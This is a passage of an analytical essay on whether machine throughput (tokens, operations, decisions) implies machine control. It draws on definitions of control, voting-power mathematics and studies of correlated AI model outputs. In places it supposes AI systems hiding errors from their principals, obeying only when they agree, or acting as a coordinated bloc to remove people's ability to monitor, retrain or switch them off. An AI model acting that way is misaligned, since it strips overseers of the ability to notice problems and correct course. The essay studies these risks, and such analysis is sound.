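A larger token count need not mean that people are using AI more or getting more out of it. The Decoder's article *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total mostly tracks computing effort, mainly because of the spread of reasoning models. Before answering, these models work through a problem in text that the user often never sees. Even a message of "Hi" can trigger dozens of steps. The article cites an analysis in which one reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. At that rate, the token count would be about 17 times higher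 even if users asked the same questions and got the same answers.

The comparison is uneven because the machine total includes hidden reasoning, while Thompson's human total, as he states, excludes thinking. Excluding hidden reasoning would treat both sides alike. If nine tenths of Google's output tokens were hidden reasoning, its visible output would be 2.7 trillion tokens a day, and the ratio would drop from 0.15 to 0.015. Google does not publish the real proportion.

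Human thought is harder to add because nobody can count it. Suppose people talk to themselves silently for a quarter of their waking day, at 150 words a minute. That makes 36,000 words, more than twice what they say and write, and would raise the human total to about 570 trillion tokens. The total would still leave out thinking without words, such as working out whether a sofa will fit through a door. It would also leave out most of what people do with their hands, such as a surgeon's work during a six-hour operation carried out in silence.

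Repeated input swells the machine total in another way. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that agents repeatedly retrieve information, read context, call tools and process feedback. Take a coding agent that works in *n* steps, adds *m* tokens of new text at each step, and rereads everything so far each time. The tokens it processes add up to

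*m* + 2*m* + 3*m* + … + *nm* = *m* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

An agent that takes 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each ends with 100,000 tokens of distinct text in its context but has processed 2.55 million, counting repeated reading. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the number of tokens processed. People also reread things, but the human total excludes all reading.

Tokens can also represent pictures and sound. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Global Times that producing a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article. A national token total can therefore rise because people are making more video clips, which makes it a poor measure of how many sentences machines have written and an even worse one of how many decisions they have made.

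An extreme case shows these effects combined. Thompson records that one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day. At 21,000 tokens per person per day, that matches the speech and writing of more than 900,000 people. The employee's software is unlikely to have had as much influence as that many people.

Token counts are still useful despite The Decoder's criticism. Hidden reasoning can change what an agent does next, and an agent that rereads its notes may make fewer mistakes. It makes sense to count all of this text when estimating how much electricity AI will need, or how much a company would have to search to find out why an agent acted as it did. But the count doesn't directly measure how much machines are deciding for people.

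### The crossing in raw operations

Machines overtook people decades ago if output is counted instead in instructions, which are single elementary steps such as adding two numbers. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that all the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007, or nearly a billion for every person alive. In 1986, the first year in their series, they could carry out about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, or some 60,000 a person.

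Measured in sums per second, machine throughput passed human throughput before most people had used a computer. If each person can do one sum a second, the world's computers could do 60,000 times as many as its people in 1986, when pocket calculators made up a large part of the world's computing power. At ten sums a second per person, the ratio would still be 6,000 to one.

As with tokens, the result depends on what counts on the human side. In 2007, humanity was far behind its machines if an operation means a sum, but far ahead if it means a nerve impulse. Hilbert and López noted that a single brain produces at most about 10¹⁷ nerve impulses a second. At that rate, the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007 would have produced about 100 million times as many impulses as their computers carried out instructions.

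Humans did not lose control when machines began doing more arithmetic than people. Anyone who expects that to happen when machines produce more tokens than people has to explain how tokens differ from computer instructions in a way that affects control.

One possible answer is that people give orders, sign contracts and pass laws in words, so a machine that writes can take part in these activities in a way that a pocket calculator can't. But that is a reason to look at which texts people act on, rather than at the total. A ten-word order to evacuate a town adds about 13 tokens to the total, while an agent rereading its own notes can add two million in a morning.

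## What it means to control an outcome

The second premise of the argument from throughput is that whoever produces most of X controls what happens. Testing that premise requires a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom explain what control is or what exactly people would lose.

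### Definitions of control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any of several such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because winning by luck isn't reliable.

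This definition is about whether people get what they want, and only indirectly about whether they can direct something else. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. Conversely, people might be unable to direct a particular AI system and still have full control of their food supply.

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A motorist whose car turns left but not right has only partial control of it. The definition implies that a controller must have desires about B, or something like them. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) separates control from causation. A golfer causes the ball's flight but can't steer it after hitting it, whereas a drone pilot can keep correcting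 the drone's course.

Kearns, a philosopher at Florida State University, treats control as a matter of degree. An agent controls a state of affairs to degree *N* if the agent's wishes or intentions cause it in the right way and make it probable to degree *N*. If a tightrope walker's intention to cross makes it 95% likely that she will, she controls her crossing to degree 0.95. The words "in the right way" rule out flukes. Suppose a waiter wants to spill soup on a rude customer, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he spills it. He doesn't control the spill, even though his wish caused it.

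Definitions from engineering and systems theory leave out the wishes and keep the goal. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* describes control by a target, which is a point or region among a system's possible states, and a direction, which is whether the system should reach the target or avoid it. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) quotes the physicist George Ellis, who observed that in a system governed by feedback the goals determine the outcome and the starting conditions do not. If a controller with goal *g* acts on a system that starts in state *s*, and *T* is the state in which the system ends up, then perfect control means

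*T*(*g*, *s*) = *g* for every *s*

Changing the starting state makes no difference to the result, while changing the goal changes the result to match.

None of these definitions mentions throughput. Kearns's account comes closest. It distinguishes how reliably an agent controls things, how finely, and how many things it controls, but the last of these counts the states of affairs controlled, not the actions taken to control them. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a dung beetle that takes a ball of dung away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle holds its course over stones, through bushes and even across an experimenter's hand. Its behaviour looks goal-directed because it keeps the same direction while its steps vary, and the number of steps depends mostly on how rough the ground is.

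### What control requires

Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a firm or a country, and it can be part of its own system. For example, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was part of the system that got him there, along with as many as 400,000 workers. They argue that an entity is in control only if four conditions are met.

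To control an outcome, an entity must be able to set goals and change them. A person in a coma can't set goals, and neither can a parliament on a question that deadlocks it. The entity must also be able to change its goals because plans fail. For example, a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road may miss the flight and the holiday.

The system also needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again. A lorry driver can fail at any of these steps. The sun may blind him, he may be too tired to respond to what he sees, or his brakes may not work.

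The next element is *requisite variety*, the capacity to counter whatever disturbs the system. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its owner has capped its output to save fuel, the house will be as cold as if the heater were too small.

Finally, the system's parts must have *aligned* goals for the work they do together. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar. Alignment can also fail between equals, as when one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output.

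This framework accounts for volume under requisite variety. A company that can easily answer one complaint may miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive at once. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. Machine output can take control away from people in cases like these, but the damage depends on how much of it someone has to deal with relative to their capacity. A billion messages that nobody needs to read would raise the throughput ratio just as much without harming the courts.

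The requirements can also conflict. A delegate with more freedom can handle surprises better, but it also has more ways to depart from the principal's goals. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people must give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. A manager who approves every step her engineers take makes a larger share of the decisions, and may get a worse product as a result.

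### Control at different levels

Chin and colleagues argue that, because goals form a hierarchy, people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. If a delivery driver skids off the road, the company can still make the delivery by sending another lorry. They apply the same idea to the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded and probably reached New York. The iceberg ruptured five, and the crew lost the ship. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have arrived, though later and colder. The loss spread upwards because nothing at each level could replace what had failed.

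This is a problem for the share version of the argument, in which whoever makes most of the decisions is in charge. Suppose machines make 99% of the decisions in a hospital, including when to reorder gloves, which lift to send and how to arrange the cleaning rota. The staff may still decide which patients to treat and how. Machines could also make 99% of the decisions in a hospital where they make the medical decisions and people order the gloves, so their share of the decisions doesn't show at which level they make them.

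One weakness of the framework is that it makes control depend partly on ambition. Chin and colleagues count an entity as in control if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that can reliably achieve them. By that standard, a prisoner who only wants to finish his book is in control, and people losing their power to shape the world could regain control by wanting less. Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on context. This lets them discuss thermostats and nations in the same terms, but makes it hard to say whether humanity has more or less control than it had a century ago.

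Dennett's definition fits the prisoner's case better because it covers every state the cell door can be in, not only the one he currently wants. The prisoner doesn't control the door, since it would stay shut even if he wanted it open.

### The counterfactual test

One test of whether a party controls an outcome is whether the outcome would have changed if that party had wanted something else. Suppose a couple eat Thai food because they both want it, but would have eaten Italian food if they had preferred that. They control what they have for dinner. If the Thai restaurant is the only one open, they still get what they want, but they don't control it.

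The outcome has to change in the direction of the wish. A teenager who always does the opposite of what his father asks is certainly responding to his father's wishes, but the father doesn't control the length of his son's hair. (If the father caught on and started asking for the opposite of what he wanted, he would.)

The test also has to cover wishes that the delegate would dislike. A butler may serve dinner whenever his employer prefers, but secretly throw away her letter telling an agent to sell the house and dismiss the staff. She controls when dinner is served but not whether the house is sold. The same problem applies to Musk's hope that an AI with good values would look after people. They might live very well under such a system and still get what they wanted only when the AI agreed with them.

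Feedback makes it harder to say which party is the controller. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, points out that a thermostat controls the heating, but the heating also helps set the room temperature, which makes the thermostat switch. He concludes that which part is the controller depends on one's point of view. This holds for the thermostat and the heating, since each causes changes in the other, but not for the householder and the room, because only the householder wants a particular temperature. If she had wanted 18 degrees instead of 21, the room would have settled at 18.

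The test is hard to apply mainly because it depends on something that didn't happen. Anyone can test a thermostat by turning the dial, but nobody can rerun a year of a government or a large company with different wishes. The evidence there has to come from smaller trials and from knowledge of how the organisation works. A delegate can also pass many small trials and fail a large one, as the butler did.

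### Slow principals with fast delegates

Control can pass through an intermediary. TsviBT (2022), a writer on the Alignment Forum, uses the term "control transmission" for cases where X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. If this works, a principal who makes very few decisions can control the result of a great many.

**A householder and a thermostat.** A woman sets her thermostat to 20 degrees on 1 October and doesn't touch it again until the end of March. If the thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting once a minute, it makes 262,080 comparisons in those 182 days, while she makes one decision. She still controls the temperature, because if she had chosen 17 degrees the house would have been at 17. She will also feel the cold if something goes wrong, and the dial still works. If the thermostat hangs above a radiator and switches the heating off while the rest of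 the house is cold, she will notice within a day and can move the thermostat. But if the boiler breaks while she is abroad, the pipes may burst before she knows.

**An executive and a firm.** In Chin and colleagues' example of a delivery company, the drivers decide how to drive and unload. If 500 drivers each make a thousand small choices, the firm makes half a million choices a day that its chief executive never hears about. The company sets routes and schedules, pays bonuses, and can dismiss people.

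This works only as well as the company's information. If it pays a bonus for each barcode that a driver scans at the right address, a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. Chin and colleagues mention the American bank Wells Fargo, which critics accused of pressing staff too hard to sell each customer more accounts. Staff responded by opening many fake ones. A manager who looked only at the number of accounts would have seen the figures improve, because the fraud inflated the measure that should have revealed it.

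**Voters and a government.** A voter fills in a ballot every four or five years, while the government makes thousands of decisions in between. Voters also steer less directly than the householder does. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* distinguishes *conforming*, in which a process moves every state of a system to the desired one, from *culling*, in which it eliminates every state except the desired one. Elections are closer to culling, because voters can throw out a government after rents have risen without knowing how to lower them. Voters influence policy between elections mainly because ministers don't want to lose the next one.

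Chin and colleagues note that opinion changes continuously while elections come at fixed intervals, so a government can lose touch with what people want long before its term ends. Voters can reverse a tax rise at the next election, but not a war already fought. They lose control altogether if the government postpones the election, and much of it if the government censors the news. Control can also fail without government misconduct, as when the majority wants lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit. No government could deliver all three, so by Chin and colleagues' standard the voters haven't set a plausible goal.

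In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that genes control behaviour even though they act far too slowly to take part in it. Genes work by controlling how the body makes proteins, which he describes, in a passage quoted in Bibliomania's *Chapter-by-Chapter Anaylsis*, as a powerful but slow way of manipulating the world. Building an embryo takes months, while a leopard attack is over in seconds. Dawkins called genes "the primary policy-makers" and brains "the executives", because genes set up the brain in advance and the brain then makes the moment-to-moment decisions.

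He offered two comparisons. One, which the blogger swap quotes, is with a computer programmer, who prepares a program as well as possible but can't help it once it is playing. The other, which LitCharts quotes, is with aliens in Andromeda, who are too far away to make day-to-day decisions on Earth and so need a computer there to make them.

Advance preparation works as long as the future resembles the past. For most of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children, so genes that contributed to this desire became more common. Contraception broke that connection by letting people satisfy the desire without having children. Dawkins described contraception as a small rebellion against the genes. A gene can't detect that its carrier is taking a pill, and couldn't redesign the carrier's brain if it did. Natural selection might eventually restore the connection, for instance if people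 who strongly want children leave more descendants. But that would take many generations, and American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill only in 1960.

It is doubtful whether genes control anything. Korthof (2026) objects that genes are never active elements in an organism and so can't control it. Passive things can still have influence, though, as a written will does when it determines who inherits a house. But the person who wrote the will is dead and can't change it if the heir turns out to be dishonest. Genes similarly can't revise their goals, so they are not in control under Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires that ability.

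Genes also have no wishes. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that they can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins's reply, *In defence of selfish genes*, was that he had given "selfish" a special definition and that critics should judge his claim by it. That may justify the word, but it doesn't give genes anything like a desire that could have been different, so the counterfactual test is hard to apply to them. The gene case shows that a slow process can shape fast behaviour in advance, but it is much weaker evidence that a slow principal can stay in control.

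In Musk's own example, the cortex works largely to keep the limbic system happy, and in *Human Civilization and AI* (2018) he says the limbic system is mostly in charge. Inverse's *Elon Musk Says Neuralink Could Bring A.I. Superintelligence to the Brain* gives a different account, from a conversation with Fridman before the one in 2024. In that account, the limbic system drives impulses and the cortex tries to control them.

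Both descriptions fit a man on a diet. When he craves chocolate, he uses his intelligence to work out which shops are still open. At other times he uses it to leave chocolate off the shopping list, so that he won't have any when the next craving comes. The craving seems to set the goal, since he would have looked for crisps if he had craved crisps. But without his plan to diet there would be chocolate in the cupboard, so each part of him controls some of what he eats. The limbic system, which produces the craving, isn't particularly slow, since fear and disgust arrive very quickly. It resembles the other principals here only in that it does less of the reasoning.

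According to Musk, the limbic system controls the cortex by supplying the rewards that motivate it. The limbic system loses that control when something else supplies the rewards. An addictive drug, for example, produces satisfaction without the food or company that normally brings it, and the addict then uses their intelligence to find more of the drug. Futurism reports that Musk predicted in a post that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", using gaming slang for defeating an opponent with a single blow.

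The counterfactual test can miss this kind of failure. Suppose an app makes its users crave short videos and then gives them as many as they want. The users pass the test because the outcome follows their wishes, and they would have done something else if they had wanted to. Yet the app's designers had a large part in choosing those wishes. Chin and colleagues would treat this as damage to goal-setting, the first of their four requirements. Their example is recommendation systems that radicalise social media users.

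### Large output that steers nothing

A random number generator can have high throughput without control, the reverse of the slow principal. One that produces a billion bits a second has 100 million times the output of a fast typist, but it controls nothing because it has no goals and so could not have wanted a different outcome.

A random number generator can have large effects even though nobody controls its output. If a lottery uses one to draw the numbers, its output determines who becomes rich. The organisers deliberately prevent anyone from controlling who wins, but they do control the size of the prize, the ticket price and the odds. The lottery therefore works exactly as they want at the higher level, even though nobody controls the result of a draw at the lower level.

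Now suppose someone wires the generator to the heating in the woman's house, so that the boiler switches on and off at random. She loses control of the temperature, but the generator doesn't gain it. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can likewise cause people to lose control through disruption alone. They give the example of AI agents that unintentionally shut down a cloud computing service while working on its code.

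If disruption is enough for people to lose control, the argument from throughput avoids one of its difficulties. In its standard form, the conclusion seemed to require that machines act together and take control for themselves. But a billion chatbots with no common purpose could still disrupt things enough to leave people unable to get what they want. The danger then comes from what the machines are connected to. For example, the generator's billion bits a second ruin the heating when they drive the boiler, but have no effect when they go to a disk that nobody reads.

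### Three conditions for keeping control

The slow principals who stay in control have three things in common:

- The delegate responds to the principal's goals, including when those goals change.
- The principal can notice when something has gone wrong.
- The principal can still change course, because instructions or a replacement would work and the harm isn't yet permanent.

Dennett's example of a pilot flying a drone from the ground makes it easy to see that control can fail in different ways. The pilot depends on feedback about the effects of every push on the joystick. If the video link fails, the drone still responds to the joystick, but the pilot can't see that it is heading for a hill. If the radio link fails instead, the pilot can watch the crash but can't prevent it. And if the drone has an autopilot that steers toward a destination of its own, both links may work perfectly while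 the drone doesn't follow the pilot's instructions. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish imagined moving the pilot's controls on board step by step, until the only agent controlling the drone is the drone itself.

The table shows which condition breaks down in each of the earlier cases.

| Principal | What goes wrong | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Householder | The boiler breaks while she is abroad | Noticing |
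| Executive | Staff open fake accounts to meet a target | Response to the real goal, and noticing |
| Voters | The government starts a war between elections | Changing course |
| Genes | People use contraception | All three |
| Limbic system | An app reshapes what people crave | None |

The last row shows that the three conditions are incomplete. A delegate that can alter its principal's goals can satisfy all of them, because none of them requires the goals to be the principal's own.

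The number of decisions isn't on the list, but time is, because the principal has to notice a problem and change course before the damage is permanent. Wiener's factory owner had an obedient factory and the authority to stop it, but he learned six months late that his bottles were unsaleable. How quickly a principal needs to respond depends on the delegate. A householder can safely ignore a good thermostat for weeks, while a parent teaching a teenager to drive can't look away for five seconds. A principal can therefore check a reliable delegate less often, but a principal who stops checking altogether will eventually have no grounds for thinking the delegate is still reliable.

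### Whether AI resembles these delegates

One could object that most of these delegates are safe for reasons that don't apply to AI. Human delegates share many interests with the people they act for, which limits how bad things get when nobody is checking. Ministers breathe the same air as voters, and most employees don't want their company to go bankrupt. An AI system doesn't need clean air or a salary, so if its goals differed from people's, there might be little to limit the harm it did.

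This is a good reason not to infer too much from firms and governments, but it is weaker than it seems, because people also delegate successfully where interests conflict. Chin and colleagues imagine a driver who steals the lorry and its goods. He is human, but his interests clearly differ from the company's. Companies protect themselves against such people with audits, contracts and the police. But those protections also rely on human traits. Thieves can be imprisoned and usually want to avoid it, and it is unclear what would deter an AI system in the same way.

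Ordinary software differs from AI in having no goals of its own that could diverge from its user's. A thermostat may be faulty, but it won't report a false temperature to stop the householder from turning the dial. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) distinguishes control systems, whose goals come from a designer or a process of selection, from agents, which can generate their own. Chin and colleagues would count an AI system as an entity once its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. A coding agent that works out its own intermediate goals is somewhere between a thermostat and a human employee. The more it resembles the employee, the less reassuring the comparison with a thermostat becomes, because the principal may have to notice errors that the agent is hiding.

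Software without goals isn't automatically safe, though. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until the price of a book passed 23 million dollars. Both programs were following their rules, not pursuing aims of their own, and the sellers weren't watching.

The relation between genes and brains is the closest precedent for the loss of control that people fear from AI. Brains act faster than genes can and pursue goals that need not include spreading those genes, as when people use contraception. But people can monitor and correct AI in ways that genes never could with brains, because they can read a system's logs, test it, retrain it and switch it off. Without those abilities, the precedent would be a bad one. People could lose them by depending too heavily on the system, or because the system worked to take them away, and either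 could happen while machines still made only a minority of the decisions.

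## Why some decisions count for more than others

The share version of the argument implies that a party making 99% of the decisions has about 99% of the influence. That would be true if every decision mattered equally and the effects of separate decisions added up, but often neither condition holds.

### The weight of a decision

The *weight* of a decision is what is at stake in it, for everyone it affects, multiplied by the chance that it changes the outcome:

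weight = stake × (probability of the outcome if the decision goes one way − probability if it goes the other way)

The part in brackets comes from voting theory. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) defines a voter's power as the probability that a party wins if that voter supports it, minus the probability that it wins if the voter supports its rival. The voting theorist Ines Lindner calls this the practical difference a voter makes.

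Suppose a delivery company's software chooses routes for a million parcels a day. A late parcel costs 10 cents, and choosing the worse route makes a parcel late one time in ten, so each choice has a weight of 1 cent. Together, the day's choices have a weight of $10,000. The company's owner makes one decision that day, whether to close the network, which would also end the routing. The network is worth $50 million to its customers and staff, and if she closes it, there is a 90% chance that nobody will rescue it. Her decision therefore has a weight of $45 million, equal to about 12 years of routing, even though the software made 99.9999% of the day's decisions.

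Weighing decisions is harder than counting them, because someone has to estimate how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. People will disagree, for example, about what a village post office is worth. Counting avoids that disagreement only by giving equal importance to closing the post office and routing one parcel.

Adding up weights can mislead too, because the chance that one decision changes the outcome depends on the others. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three largest districts form a majority, so those three have equal power, even though one has twice as many votes as another. The district with 2 votes has no power, because it can never change the result.

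Adding up the stakes of the delivery software's individual choices can mislead in another way. The $10,000 figure assumed that the choices would go wrong separately, a few at a time. If a fault sends all million parcels to one depot, the depot jams, customers leave and the company may have to close the network. When choices go wrong from a shared cause, the harm can be thousands of times the sum of their individual harms.

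### How a small bloc can win

In a 1946 paper on majority voting, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose studied the power of people who always vote together. Wellcome Collection's *Graph and Tabulated Data* (1946) lists a table of his from about that year called "Percentages of Decisions Controlled by Resolute Blocs". A *resolute bloc* is a group whose members all vote the same way whatever anyone else does.

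Suppose *N* people each vote on a proposal by tossing a fair coin, with a yes counting as +1 and a no as −1. Each vote has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Because the votes are independent, their variances add, so the total, *D*, has a variance of *N* and a standard deviation of √*N*. For large *N*, *D* follows the normal distribution, or bell curve.

Now add a bloc of *k* voters who all vote yes. The proposal passes if *D* + *k* is above zero, which has a probability of

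*P*(*D* > −*k*) ≈ Φ(*k*/√*N*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a normally distributed quantity comes out less than *z* standard deviations above its average.

With 8.3 billion people, √*N* is about 91,000. A bloc of 91,000 therefore wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84%, although it casts only one vote for every 91,000 that people cast. A bloc twice that size wins about 98% of the time.

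The 84% chance of passing overstates the bloc's power, because the proposal would have passed half the time without the bloc. If the bloc had voted no, the proposal would still have passed 16% of the time. Gelman and colleagues define the bloc's power as the difference between the two, which is 68%. That is still large for such a small group. By comparison, an individual coin-tosser has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of deciding the vote.

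If copies of one AI model voted alike, they could steer the result as a bloc with only a tiny share of the votes. Machines could then be in charge without making most of the decisions, so the version of the argument based on their share of decisions seems to understate the risk from small shares.

### When people vote alike too

The calculation assumes a single yes-or-no question on which every vote counts equally, people are evenly split on average, and votes are independent. Most decisions never go to a vote, and whoever chooses which questions are voted on can have more influence than any voter.

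If the public leans even slightly against the proposal, the bloc has almost no chance of winning. If each person votes no with probability 50.1% instead of 50%, the expected majority against the proposal is 16.6 million votes. The bloc then needs 16.6 million members, over 180 times as many as before, to have an even chance.

People also influence one another, read the same newspapers and belong to parties. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) recounts how Penrose himself noticed this in 1952. He observed that if voters were independent, the squared difference between the two sides' votes, divided by the number of voters, should average 1. In 26 American presidential elections, the average was much larger. Penrose concluded that people were voting in blocs, and used the average to estimate the blocs' size.

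If people vote in blocs of *b*, the standard deviation of *D* rises from √*N* to √(*bN*), and a machine bloc has to grow by the same factor to win as often. The table shows how many machine votes it takes to win 84% of the time against 8.3 billion human votes, under different assumptions about people.

| How people vote | Machine votes needed | As a share of human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, like fair coins | 91,000 | 0.001% |
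| In independent blocs of 1,000 | 2.9 million | 0.03% |
| In independent blocs of a million | 91 million | 1.1% |
| With a yes share that averages 50% and varies by 5 percentage points from vote to vote | 830 million | 10% |
| With every yes share from 0 to 100% equally likely | 5.7 billion | 68% |

The spread in the fourth row comes from an illustration by Gelman and colleagues, where one standard deviation is 5 points. In the last row, a machine bloc smaller than the human electorate has a power of *k*/*N*, the ratio of its votes to people's. Doubling the bloc's size doubles its power, so the share version's arithmetic is right in that row, at least for votes.

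How widely people influence one another determines which row is closest to reality. Le Breton and colleagues show that if only small groups such as families vote alike, one person's chance of being decisive is still proportional to 1/√*N*. If the electorate consists of a few large groups, such as regions, the chance is proportional to 1/*N*. Gelman and colleagues tested this on American and European elections and found that the chance was roughly proportional to 1/*N*. Large electorates produce far fewer close results than they would if everyone voted by tossing a coin.

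*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) nevertheless defends the assumption that people vote independently for designing future voting rules in the Council of the European Union. There is a case for that when a constitution has to treat all voters alike, whatever alliances they later form. But whether 91,000 machines could outvote humanity depends on how people actually vote, and on that evidence the machines couldn't.

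Human correlation can also help a small bloc, if people copy the bloc. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) studies a mathematical model in which voters adopt one another's opinions, except for a few "zealots" who never change theirs. With *Z*₊ zealots on one side and *Z*₋ on the other, the average lead of the first side settles at

(*Z*₊ − *Z*₋) / (*Z*₊ + *Z*₋)

The number of ordinary voters doesn't appear in the formula. If 300 zealots favour a new road and 100 oppose it, the lead is 0.5, so on average three quarters of the town supports the road, however big the town is. Real people don't copy opinions so mechanically, but a chatbot that millions of people consult and whose answers never change would have more influence than a count of its votes would show.

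### When decisions cancel out

Penrose's calculation also applies when people are the small bloc that votes together. Suppose machines cast a trillion votes at random, favoring neither side, and a million people all vote yes. The square root of a trillion is a million, so the people win 84% of the time, even though the machines cast 99.9999% of the votes.

This cancelling needs almost complete independence. If every pair among *m* machine votes has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of their total is

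√(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*)

When *m* is large and *ρ* is above zero, this is close to *m*√*ρ*. For a trillion votes with a correlation of only 0.01, it is 100 billion, compared with 1 million with no correlation. Even if everyone on earth voted the same way, they would have little effect on the result. So machine decisions may not cancel out even when no one has coordinated them.

Some effects can't cancel out. A program that sets a price too high may offset another that sets it too low, but deleting one company's records doesn't offset deleting another's. Random machine decisions that cause this kind of loss do more total damage as their number grows, even though they have no common direction.

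### How alike AI models are

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models make the same choices. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. They told some participants just to answer, some that they would be rewarded for matching another participant, and some that they would be rewarded for differing. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

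| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models were therefore much more alike than people even when there was no reward for matching or differing. They were also better at matching without communicating, so copies of a model might be able to act as a bloc even if they can't exchange messages. They were worse than people at giving different answers when rewarded for it. Copies of Gemma 3 still agreed 93% of the time. Models that reason before they answer did better, and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only 12% of the time.

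In forecasting, agreement means that extra copies add little information. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70. A standard formula converts that into an effective number of independent forecasters:

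*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

This gives about 1.4 for both ten copies and a thousand. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Going up to 40 copies didn't help.

Part of the likeness comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of another model, Tulu 3, before and after a training step that pushes it towards preferred answers. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The correlation between different models was about 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. So even if a town's residents all chose different assistants, they would get much less variety than the number of brands suggests.

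Models from different companies may be even more alike on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

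Better models don't seem to make more independent decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones more often gave the same wrong answer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. As companies replace weaker models with stronger ones, their machines may behave more like a single bloc.

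The meaning of these numbers depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that there is no neutral baseline for this, and that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when researchers change the baseline or the choice of models and questions. Two students can both write that Paris is the capital of France without copying each other. Lawyers may fall for a tempting wrong answer to a law question as often as models do, so we can't treat the 87% as specific to machines without a human comparison. The experiment on naming cities includes one, so it is better evidence, though the task is trivial.

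The tests also put the same question to every model, whereas working assistants get different instructions. If a million people each name the restaurant they want booked, the bookings will be as varied as the people, but if they all ask for "somewhere nice", the model's own leanings can affect the choice much more. The bloc is therefore likely to appear in the choices that users leave unspecified.

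A bloc in this sense need not steer outcomes either. Copies that all make the same mistake about Colombian law and the same mistake about football err together without pursuing a goal. Penrose's bloc was resolute because it wanted a particular outcome. To act like that, the copies would need a consistent bias across many decisions, such as a preference for one company's products. If the company trained that preference into them, the company has control, since the copies would have chosen differently if it had wanted something else. If the preference is an accident of training, millions of purchases may change without anyone intending it.

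### Kahn's tyranny of small decisions

A defender of the share version can answer that small decisions add up, even without a bloc. The economist Alfred Kahn made this case in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", prompted by the loss of the passenger railway at Ithaca, New York. Travellers had gradually switched to cars, buses and planes, and the railway closed for lack of passengers, although it had been the most dependable way to travel in bad weather.

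Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his general point. If a hundred consumers choose a small option *x*, their choices may add up to a large market decision *X*, equal to 100*x*. It doesn't follow that they "would have voted for that outcome" if asked.

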